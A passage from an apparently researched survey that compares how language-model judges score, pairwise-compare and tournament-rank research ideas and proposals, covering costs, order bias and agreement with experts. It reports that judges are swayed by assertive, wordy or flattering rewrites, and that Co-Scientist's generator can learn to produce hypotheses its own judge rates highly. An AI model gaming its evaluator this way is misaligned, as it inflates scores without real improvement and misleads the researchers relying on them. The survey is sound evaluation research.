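### Why a strict judge can still rank well

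Some repeated errors are harmless to a ranking. In *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (not the Shi paper with the same main title), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. They measured agreement with people by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement. Mistral 7B scored only 66, and a simple program that checked whether the answer contained the reference text scored 64, compared with about 87 for GPT-4 Turbo. Yet Mistral 7B's and the program's rankings of the nine models had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

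Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher, who gives everyone lower marks but still ranks them in the same order. If a judge rejects 20% of each model's correct answers, a model that gets 80% right scores 64%, and one that gets 60% right scores 48%. The order changes only if the judge is stricter with some models than with others. If it rejects 40% of the first model's correct answers because they sound hesitant, and 10% of the second's, the scores become 48% and 54%.

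A judge's errors cancel out less when it ranks ideas than when it ranks chatbots. Each chatbot's score came from 400 answers, so a mistake on one answer hardly mattered, but an idea is a single text. A preference for confident writing also affects some ideas more than others, because some researchers hedge more.

### What to report

Order-swap consistency should be reported separately for pairs of ideas that are close and pairs that are far apart. A judge that keeps 62% of its verdicts on the closer half of pairs and 98% on the more distant half has the same average as one that keeps 80% on both, but the second judge changes 20% of its verdicts on the more distant half, where the better idea should be clear. The gap between two ideas should be estimated from known results or, if there are none, from a different judge. Strengths fitted to the judge's own verdicts are unsuitable because every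 changed verdict counts as a tie, which makes the pair look closer.

Accuracy should include a measure for the top of the list, such as how often the judge's first choice is the best idea, or how much of the possible gain over a random choice it achieves. Suppose the five ideas A, D, B, E and C turn out to be worth 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3 points. A random choice would be worth 6 on average, so the largest possible gain is 3 points. The judge chose D, so it missed the best idea but gained 2 points, two thirds of the possible gain.

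A laboratory needs results from many pools to estimate how accurate a judge is. If a judge ranked the best of five ideas first in 10 of 20 past pools, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 27% to 73%. The whole interval is above the 20% expected from guessing, but it is too wide to distinguish most judges from one another.

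## The protocols compared on the same material

Researchers who have run pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison on the same texts disagree about which works better. One study found that judges were easier to mislead when they compared texts, while another found that comparison revealed differences in quality that did not show up in the scores.

### Differences that shouldn't matter

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily distractor features sway a judge. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. They ran the test with direct comparisons and again with preferences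 derived from scores between 1 and 7. The judges were four open models from 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

| Change to the losing answer | Flips, from scores | Flips, from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Three different changes had almost the same effect, which is odd. Many of the original answers came from much weaker models than o3-mini, so rewriting may have made them clearer as well as changing their tone. Rewriting the answers without adding a trait would show how many preferences flip from rewriting alone.

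A second experiment avoids part of this problem. It used 400 prompts with formatting rules that software can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the judge was told to consider only those rules. When both answers followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. Scoring produced a tie 85–93% of the time, while pairwise comparison did so only 2–7% of the time, although the prompt offered a tie as an option.

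Tripathi and colleagues then paired a correct answer with one that broke one, two or all three of the rules. Both protocols usually identified the better answer. But when the worse answer sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of scores hardly changed.

Tone can also affect scoring, however. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review each paper separately, and all six favoured the confident versions.

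### Differences that should matter

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 and also compared the two answers in each pair directly, with a tie option.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
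| Share of the possible improvement over a random pick | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which inflates the last row for both methods.

About 16 of the 20 percentage points gained in the third row came from pairs with tied scores. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When it compared those answers directly, it picked the favoured one 78.5% of the time.

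Scoring each answer several times recovered less of this information. In a smaller test with 500 prompts and four answers to each, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Does comparing magnify small differences?

Both results would make sense if comparing ideas directly magnifies small differences, whether real or irrelevant. Suppose a judge's impressions of ideas X and Y differ by 0.3 points, and it rounds each score to a whole number. The scores will differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the impressions, which happens 30% of the time on average. A direct comparison registers the difference every time.

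| X's real advantage | Y's advantage from tone | Comparison | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | X wins | X higher 30%, tie 70% |
| 0 | 0.3 | Y wins | Y higher 30%, tie 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Y wins | Y higher 20%, tie 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | X wins | X always higher |

The first row corresponds to the gains with GPT-5, and the second to the equal answers that comparisons did not score as ties. The last two rows show why an assertive tone does more damage when the real difference is small.

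Comparing must have given tone more weight relative to the rules, because when the worse answer was assertive, scores stayed accurate in cases where comparisons failed. Rounding alone could make scores tie where a comparison goes wrong, but it couldn't make them favour the right answer. A forced choice doesn't explain the failures either, since judges in both studies could have called a tie and rarely did.

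One possible reason is that a judge shown two texts together pays most attention to their differences. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, consider this an advantage, because an error that looks plausible alone can stand out next to a correct solution. But if two answers are equally correct, a difference in tone may stand out instead. Telling the judge to ignore everything except the criterion isn't enough to prevent this, since Tripathi and colleagues' prompt already asked only about formatting.

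Scoring works better when the judge gives different replies different scores. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the protocols overall. Many models gave every reply the same score, so their scores couldn't be used to choose between replies. But when Qwen 2.5 72B judged coherence, its scores agreed with the reference labels better than its comparisons did (0.35 against 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

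### How accurate comparisons need to be

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, showed why people's scores can be worse than their comparisons. If both kinds of judgement contained the same errors, scores would never be worse, because anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. But people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting, so the errors can differ.

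They gave seven tasks to 100 online workers each and randomly assigned every worker to score or to compare. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. These are the revised figures from a longer version of the paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015):

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
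| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so the figures measure how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but sometimes only slightly fewer.

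A comparison also contains less information than a score, so Shah and colleagues asked how much less noisy comparisons must be to be as accurate. In their model, a score is an idea's true quality plus noise with variance v, and a comparison shows whether the true gap between two ideas plus noise with variance u is positive. They proved that with n judgements of d ideas, the average squared error is v × d/n for scores and a constant times u × d/n for comparisons. If there are enough judgements, the better method depends on the noise and on how widely the ideas vary in quality, but not on the number of ideas or judgements.

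Their proof doesn't determine the constant precisely enough to be useful. If true quality ranges from −1 to 1 and u is 1, the upper limit in the 2014 paper is over 500 million times the lower one. But for ideas of nearly equal quality, we can calculate the break-even point directly:

1. With n scores, each idea gets n/d of them, so the estimated gap between two ideas has a variance of 2v × d/n.
2. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the variance of the gap is about (π/2)u × d/n.
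3. A comparison contains two ideas, so the same amount of text buys only half as many. This doubles the variance to πu × d/n.
4. Comparing is therefore better if u is less than 2v/π, or about 0.64v.

The difference between two scores has a noise variance of 2v. A comparison's noise variance must be less than a third of that to justify its extra text. If single scores put a close pair in the right order 70% of the time, comparisons must do so more than 82% of the time. If scores are right 60% of the time, comparisons must be right about 67% of the time.

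GPT-5's comparisons easily passed this test on the 7,000 pairs, where scores were right 60.5% of the time and comparisons 80.6%. In *OpenDeepThink* (2026), which selects among solutions to contest problems, scores were right on 59% of 500 pairs and comparisons on 86%. The scores were too lenient to reject wrong solutions. For research proposals the answer may depend on the model, since *Tampered ML* (2026) found that comparing was 4 to 19 percentage points more accurate than scoring.

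The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that scores aren't rounded. If a judge gives two ideas a 7 on every run, scoring them again won't show which is better, so comparisons can be worthwhile even below the threshold.

Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known values. When they combined answers from five workers, comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks they could test, but scores estimated the number of spelling mistakes about as well as comparisons did. The result for city distances is doubtful because the 2015 paper revises the error rate for scores on that task from 46% to 20% but still reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.09 for the ranking based on those scores.

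### Results from other tasks

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had six open models estimate how hard medical exam questions are for real candidates. Each model rated every question once from 0 to 100 and also compared it with about 40 others, in both orders. The comparisons correlated better with real difficulty than the ratings did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and exam. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from 0.349 to 0.424 on one exam and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the other.

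Each model read every question about 81 times for those comparisons, but only once for the rating. Xiong and colleagues also tried fewer comparisons, and most models got about 95% of the full benefit from 10 to 15 per question. With five per question, which still means ten readings, comparisons did better than the single rating in only 9 of the 12 combinations. Gemma 4's five comparisons per question did slightly worse than its single rating on the second exam (0.402 against 0.411). A fair test would compare five comparisons per question with the average of ten ratings.

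A better judge can matter more than a better protocol. On questions set aside for testing, one rating per question from Claude Opus 5 gave correlations of 0.443 and 0.488, almost as high as the 0.447 and 0.494 from the best combinations of the open models' comparisons, ratings and attempts at the questions.

How the software gets a score from the model's output also matters. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* tested language models as judges of fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Comparisons beat the plain scores, which bunched around a few numbers. But when the prompts included five examples, the mean of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, was as good as comparisons or better. With Qwen 2.5 72B, this mean had correlations of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66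 with the human rankings, while comparisons reached 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56. The result favours scoring more strongly because each text appeared in about 20 to 38 comparisons on average.

Results for mathematical proofs also conflict. One team found that a pairwise tournament selected better proofs than scoring, and another found the opposite. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) repeated the test with two models, averaging 32 scores per proof, and found no clear winner. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a strong scorer with plenty of context beat both round-robin and knockout tournaments, and cost less.

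Fewer studies include group prompts. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) trained models to score candidates separately or to consider them together. Separate scoring was more accurate at picking the best candidate in one test (62.6% against 41.6%), while considering candidates together was more accurate for some yes-or-no judgements (75.9% against 60.9%). Wang, Zhang and Choi ran all three protocols, but with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. None of these studies runs all three on one dataset with current judges.

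### Unequal budgets

Many of these comparisons gave one protocol far more text to work with. The table shows how often the judge read each item on average:

| Source | Readings, scoring | Readings, comparing | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 1 | About 81 | Comparing |
| *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* | 1 | About 40 to 75 | Scoring, with weighted means |
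| Guan and Du | 1 per criterion | 3.5 per criterion | Comparing |

Counting matches or calls can hide differences in how much the judges read. Guan and Du choose among eight solutions with a knockout, in which judges compare the two solutions in each match on several criteria. They describe its seven matches as taking about as much computation as eight separate evaluations. But each match has two solutions and runs in both orders, so the judges read 28 solutions per criterion instead of 8. The knockout gave the best result in 14 of 15 tests, but in the separate evaluations the judges read less and could only approve or reject a solution on each criterion.

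Budgets often differ because researchers want to know which question gets better answers from a model, not which gets the most from a fixed budget. Many also start from benchmarks made of pairs. Scoring both items in a pair requires the same text as comparing them once, so pairwise comparison needs more computation only in larger pools. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used judges to train other models, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one.

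*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* does include a test that counts tokens. The judge chose the best of four answers by scoring each once, by comparing all six pairs, or by comparing only four pairs to match the token cost of scoring. The figures show the share of the possible improvement over a random pick:

| Judge | Prompts | Four scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
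|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Scoring did best with both judges, although the six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. This is the opposite of the result from the 7,000 pairs, but the test was small. Four comparisons did better than six, which suggests that chance affected the results. GPT-5's scores also achieved only 21% on the study's main set of 5,000 prompts, so these 40 prompts or their labels must have been unusual.

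### One budget, three protocols

Suppose a laboratory has 40 ideas, each 800 tokens (about 600 words) long. Reading them all once takes 32,000 tokens, so a budget of 320,000 tokens is enough to read each idea ten times.

| Protocol | Prompts | Idea tokens per prompt | Idea tokens in total | What each idea gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores per idea | 400 | 800 | 320,000 | Ten scores |
| Five-round Swiss tournament, both orders | 200 | 1,600 | 320,000 | Ten verdicts against five opponents |
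| Ten shuffled full lists | 10 | 32,000 | 320,000 | Ten ranks among all 40 ideas |
| Round robin, both orders | 1,560 | 1,600 | 2,496,000 | 78 verdicts against 39 opponents |

A full round robin uses almost eight times as much idea text as the other protocols. The Swiss tournament stays within the budget by comparing only 100 of the 780 pairs. The ten lists cover every pair ten times, but each prompt is about as long as the 90-passage prompts in which the judges tested by Korikov and colleagues (2024) no longer judged relevance reliably. Splitting each shuffled list into two groups of 20 would halve prompt length without using more idea text, but each list would then cover only about half the pairs.

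The amount a model writes can change these costs more than the choice of protocol does. Providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose written tokens cost five times as much, and each prompt has 200 tokens of instructions. Suppose also that the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each score or comparison, and 100 tokens per idea when it ranks a list.

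| Protocol | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost, in tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores per idea | 400,000 | 200,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Five-round Swiss tournament, both orders | 360,000 | 100,000 | 860,000 |
| Ten shuffled full lists | 322,000 | 40,000 | 522,000 |

Scoring is now the most expensive protocol because the judge writes a separate explanation for every score. For the price of the tournament, the laboratory could buy only about six scores per idea, or sixteen full lists.

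Caching favours scoring instead. Some providers charge less when a prompt begins with text the model has recently processed. Suppose repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the provider caches prompts this short, and the judge answers without written reasoning. The input for scoring each idea ten times with the same prompt then costs as much as about 69,000 tokens at the normal price, because nine of the ten runs reuse the whole prompt. The tournament's input costs as much as about 209,000, because it can reuse the instructions and the first idea in a pair but not the second. Input for the shuffled lists still costs as much as about 320,000, because each list puts the ideas in a new order.

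If the provider reveals token probabilities, the laboratory can take the weighted mean from a single run and spend the rest of the budget on differently worded questions or a stronger judge. Putting the idea before the question would let the provider reuse the idea's text for each new wording.

The prompts for the scores and the lists can all run at once, but the tournament's five rounds must run one after another. If each round takes 20 seconds, the tournament takes 100 seconds.

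Larger groups reduce the number of rounds in a knockout. *GenSelect* (2025) has a model pick the best of up to 16 solutions in one prompt, and uses a knockout for larger pools. A knockout of 64 solutions takes six rounds and 126 readings in pairs, but only two rounds and 68 readings in groups of 16.

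## Tests on research ideas and proposals

Researchers have tested judges on research ideas less often than on chatbot answers or search results, and each study usually tests only one protocol. Most studies check the judge against conference reviews or experts' opinions of the ideas, and a few check it against measured results.

### From accepted papers to new ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports one of the first large tests, run before the experiment in which 43 researchers carried out ideas. A language model generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the team needed a way to find the best of them.

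To choose a method, the researchers took 1,200 papers about language models submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference and rewrote them as project proposals. They then paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked models which paper in each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 71.4% of pairs, Claude 3 Opus on 63.5% and GPT-4o on 61.1%. The submissions were public before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, so it may have memorized some of them.

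The researchers chose pairwise comparison because models were poorly calibrated at predicting a paper's score or decision directly. This reason is weaker than it seems, because a judge that is equally lenient with every paper can still rank them correctly.

They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank all 1,200 papers in a Swiss tournament and compared the real review scores of its top ten and bottom ten. The last column is calculated on the assumption that papers with equal records always meet:

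| Rounds | Top ten, average review score | Bottom ten | Gap | Papers with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 5.72 | 0.56 | 600 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 5.24 | 0.90 | 300 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 150 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 4.99 | 0.95 | 75 |
| 5 | 6.42 | 4.69 | 1.73 | about 38 |
| 6 | 6.11 | 4.81 | 1.30 | about 19 |

Si and colleagues used five rounds from then on because that gave the best result on these papers, so the gap of 1.73 is probably larger than five rounds would produce on new papers. About 38 papers would have won all five matches, so the way the software broke ties helped decide which papers made the top ten. This may be why the gap jumped in the fifth round and shrank in the sixth.

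The judges did much worse on the study's own ideas. Experts had scored these ideas, and the researchers kept the top and bottom quarters by average score. They then checked how often a judge placed an idea in the correct half:

| Judge | Scoring each idea | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | 53.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time. These four figures and the 43.3% for a fifth judge taken from another research system are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests the test had about 60 ideas. If so, Claude got only one more idea right by comparing than by scoring, and the 95% confidence interval around its 53.3% runs from about 41% to 65%. The test can't show which protocol is better, or even that either beats guessing.

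The experts barely agreed with each other either. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time. The judges' test was slightly different, because it compared them with the average of all the reviewers, which is a less noisy standard. On the split-half test, reviewers of the ICLR papers agreed 71.9% of the time. Both the reviewers and Claude were far more reliable on submitted papers than on untested ideas, although Claude's two tests had different designs.

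One of the researchers also picked 49 ideas by hand from the generated pool, and only 17 of them were among the 49 the tournament had selected. Reviewers gave the hand-picked ideas higher average scores on all five criteria, including 5.34 against 4.85 for overall quality. The difference in overall quality is about twice its standard error if the reviews are treated as independent. These results suggest that the tournament missed some of the ideas experts would have liked best.

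### How well judges predict experts' preferences

*Ideation Arena* is a much larger test with newer judges. Fourteen models and several research agents read the titles and abstracts of a published paper's references, then proposed a new method. Without knowing which system had written each proposal, 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 comparisons between pairs of them. For overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest their own time and resources in.

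Fourteen language models then judged the same pairs. They got half credit when the experts had called a tie, so guessing would score about 51%. The table shows seven of them. The last column comes from a later test on 500 comparisons:

| Judge | Agreement with experts, overall quality | Agreement with experts, feasibility | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 72.6% | 64.6% | – |
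| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 60.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 65.5% | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 65.1% | 57.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3% | 57.7% | 86.6% |
| Mistral Large | 62.8% | 58.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 55.7% | 45.0% |

Feasibility was the hardest criterion, and only three of the fourteen judges scored above 60% on it. The experts also agreed with each other least on feasibility (53.8%), so the judges' low scores partly reflect disagreement among the experts. Length had a similar effect on judges and experts. When two systems were of similar strength, experts judging overall quality preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time, and the judges preferred it 58.9% of the time.

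On overall quality, two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time, with ties counted as half. Gemini agreed with experts 72.6% of the time, but this doesn't show that it judges ideas better than an expert does. A judge can match individual experts more often than they match each other by predicting what most of them prefer.

Suppose most experts prefer one proposal in each pair, and each expert picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both pick it or both pick the other, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². For experts to agree 56.8% of the time, q must be about 0.684. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a randomly chosen expert 68.4% of the time. That is almost 12 points more often than experts agree with each other, so the judge would seem better than the experts even though it only repeats their majority view.

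If q varies from pair to pair, a judge's maximum score is even lower than 68.4%. Gemini scored higher than that, so its score and the experts' 56.8% agreement can't come from the same pairs and the same kind of labels. The 56.8% also conflicts with the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 reported in the study. Alpha corrects agreement for chance. When two options are equally common, an alpha of 0.61 means about 80% agreement, while 56.8% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.14. The judges clearly predict experts' preferences better than chance, but these numbers don't show whether another expert would predict them better still.

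The later test measured how often judges kept their verdict when the two proposals swapped places. Ten of the eleven judges did so on 70.6% to 92.5% of pairs, while GPT-4o did so on 45.0%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate judge, was no longer available, so its consistency under swapping is unknown.

Order-swap consistency was a poor guide to accuracy here. Across the eleven judges, the Spearman correlation between consistency and agreement with the experts on overall quality (averaged over both orders) is 0.40, or 0.20 without GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3.2 kept its verdict on 71.3% of pairs and Qwen3-Max on 92.5%, yet they agreed with the experts almost equally often (67.5% and 67.1%). With 500 comparisons, each judge's accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the order of the judges in the middle is mostly uncertain.

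### Comparing new ideas with reviewed papers

Chain of Ideas, a 2024 system, evaluates ideas by comparing them in pairs. In *LigBench*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the system compares generated ideas only with each other, which makes it hard to measure them against human research.

*LigBench* instead compares each new idea with published papers whose review scores are known. The process has four steps:

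1. A language model reduces the idea to its main target, core breakthrough, methods and experimental design, so that differences in format matter less.
2. The software finds similar papers in a collection of over 11,000 conference submissions, which a model has reduced to the same four parts.
3. A judge compares the idea with each paper on overall rating, contribution and soundness.
4. After each comparison, an Elo-style update moves the idea's score up or down on a scale from 0 to 5. Beating a highly rated paper raises the score more than beating a weak one. The process stops when the score settles.

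Wang and colleagues tested the comparison step on 269 pairs of similar papers, using the reviewers' scores as the standard:

| Judge | Overall rating | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6% | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on other pairs | 75.5% | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 61.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | 54.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.0% | 69.5% | 82.6% |
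| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 made most of its mistakes on close pairs. When it got the overall rating wrong, the two papers' scores differed by 0.11 points on average. The papers and their reviews are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training, which could explain part of the jump from 54% for GPT-4.1 to 82% for GPT-5. The results from the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B are better evidence that the descriptions themselves contain useful signals, because its extra training included none of the test papers.

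In a separate check, researchers with PhD-level experience compared 100 pairs of ideas, and the judge agreed with their overall rating on 71% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.6% on these rewritten papers, while its preview version scored 72.6% on the generated proposals in *Ideation Arena*. The labels may explain some of that difference, since averages of several reviewers' scores are more stable than one expert's vote.

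*LigBench*'s scores are harder to trust than its comparisons. On 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025, it correctly rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with average overall ratings of 2.55 and 2.04. But it gave ideas generated by GPT-5 an average of 3.69, and those by GPT-5.2 an average of 3.97. Taken literally, these scores mean that GPT-5.2's untested ideas are far better than papers accepted at a leading conference.

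A likelier explanation is that the judge favours the way models describe ideas, such as with greater ambition or more detail, even after all the texts are put in the same format. A laboratory that uses finished papers as anchors could therefore overestimate its whole pool. Earlier proposals in the same style, with known results, would be safer anchors. The main results don't include direct scores from the same judges, so they don't show whether the comparisons worked better than asking for a score.

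### Co-Scientist's tournament

Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses while it is still generating them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which every hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Similar hypotheses are more likely to be matched, and new or highly rated ones get priority. For leading hypotheses, the judge simulates a scientific debate over several turns before picking a winner. Lower-ranked ones get a single, shorter comparison to save computation.

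The system also revises its leading hypotheses and combines them into new ones. A revised hypothesis enters the tournament as a new competitor, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. Another part of the system finds patterns in the reviews and debates and adds them to the prompts for later rounds.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the debate prompt was worth the extra computation, using pairs in which one idea was known to be correct. On 2,000 pairs chosen without regard to rating, the debate prompt was about as accurate as a simple comparison when both used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and more accurate when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 1,800 pairs of highly rated ideas, it was more accurate with both models. This supports using debates only near the top of the ranking, at least with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

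They also swapped the order of the ideas in 2,000 pairs. With the simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured whichever idea came second. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias, even though one idea still comes first in a debate. But the test doesn't show whether the debate itself helped or whether any prompt that produced as much reasoning would have done the same. It also doesn't show how many verdicts changed, because it measured only whether score changes after a swap leaned towards one position.

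### Why a rising Elo rating is weak evidence

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups, from the earliest to the latest. The best hypothesis and the average of the top ten both had higher Elo ratings in later groups. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the hypotheses improve as the system uses more computation.

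An Elo rating, however, measures only how often the judge prefers an idea to others in the same pool. Suppose each revision makes a hypothesis more detailed and more confidently worded but no more likely to be true, and the judge prefers the revised version 64% of the time. Each revision then gains about 100 points on the one before, just as it would if the science had improved.

Co-Scientist is especially vulnerable to this problem because the same family of models generates, revises and judges the hypotheses, and comments from past matches influence new hypotheses. The system can therefore learn to produce hypotheses its judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on an independent standard.

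They did check the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions. The ratings are therefore informative when a question has a known answer. This is weaker evidence that they work for open research problems, where a judge can't easily tell a correct hypothesis from one that only sounds plausible.

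In a more relevant check, experts wrote 11 research goals and ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models for each goal from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, and the highest ratings for novelty and impact. But four equally good systems would each be expected to average 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals, so the ranking is compatible with no difference between the systems. The experts also compared systems with one another, so their ranking doesn't test whether highly rated hypotheses within Co-Scientist's pool are better than low-rated ones.

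Four language models also ranked the four systems' outputs on 15 goals, and every model preferred Co-Scientist. This is close to group ranking, but it doesn't show how well group ranking works, because the researchers didn't have the same models score the same outputs one at a time or compare them in pairs. None of the other studies in this section tests group ranking on ideas either. *SciDER* uses it to select ideas, but that isn't evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

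The laboratory checks are stronger evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five from its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Experts then chose three more candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence for this use, and one, KIRA6, was effective. In one leukaemia cell line, it worked at an eighteenth of the concentration needed in the non-leukaemia control cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control.

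These experiments don't show how much the ranking contributed, because the researchers tested no low-ranked candidates and experts made the final selection. Perhaps the experts would have done as well choosing from a random sample of the whole pool. To find out, a laboratory would have to test some low-ranked candidates, without telling the people running the experiments which were which. If half of the high-ranked candidates worked and a fifth of the low-ranked ones did, testing about 40 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

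### Proposals for beam time

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had proposal records that could be checked against later publications. The laboratory's Spallation Neutron Source receives more than 500 proposals per cycle from scientists who want to use its instruments, and human reviewers score each one. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare every pair of past proposals within each cycle for three instruments. Gemini summarised the two proposals, compared them and gave reasons before naming a winner or a tie. A Bradley-Terry model then turned the results into a ranking.

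Each comparison used about 4,900 tokens of input and 1,250 of output, and cost $0.0046. The output was a fifth of the tokens but two thirds of the cost. At that price, a round robin is affordable for short proposals. Comparing every pair among 50 proposals costs about $5.60, or $11.30 if each pair is compared in both orders. Ding and colleagues estimate that one human review costs about $55, so reviewing each of the 50 once would cost about $2,700.

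The Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 across cycles, with most values around 0.6. The researchers used each ranking to break ties in the other, which makes the agreement look better than it was. They also report that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 after removing the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements, but removing disagreements would raise any correlation.

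The researchers then checked which ranking better identified proposals that led to publications. They could do this only for accepted proposals, since rejected ones never got to run their experiments. For each cycle they calculated

M = sum of (1 − R) × publications / total publications

where R is a proposal's rank, scaled so that 0 is the top and 1 is the bottom. M is 1 if all the publications came from the top proposal, 0 if they all came from the bottom one, and 0.5 on average if the ranking is random.

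| Instrument | M, judge's ranking | M, human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-SANS | 0.481 | 0.474 |
| POWGEN | 0.542 | 0.514 |

Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge was no worse than human reviewers at finding proposals likely to lead to publications. At EQ-SANS, however, neither the judge's ranking nor the reviewers' did better than a random order would, so the judge was matching reviewers who showed little or no skill at the task.

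Either ranking could still be useful. The reviewers' scores had already determined which proposals were accepted, so the test left out the ones they scored lowest. Accepted proposals tend to be similar in quality, and whether they lead to a publication also depends on how the experiment goes and how quickly the team writes it up. A fairer test would accept a few proposals at random and follow them along with the rest.

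### Choosing experiments before running them

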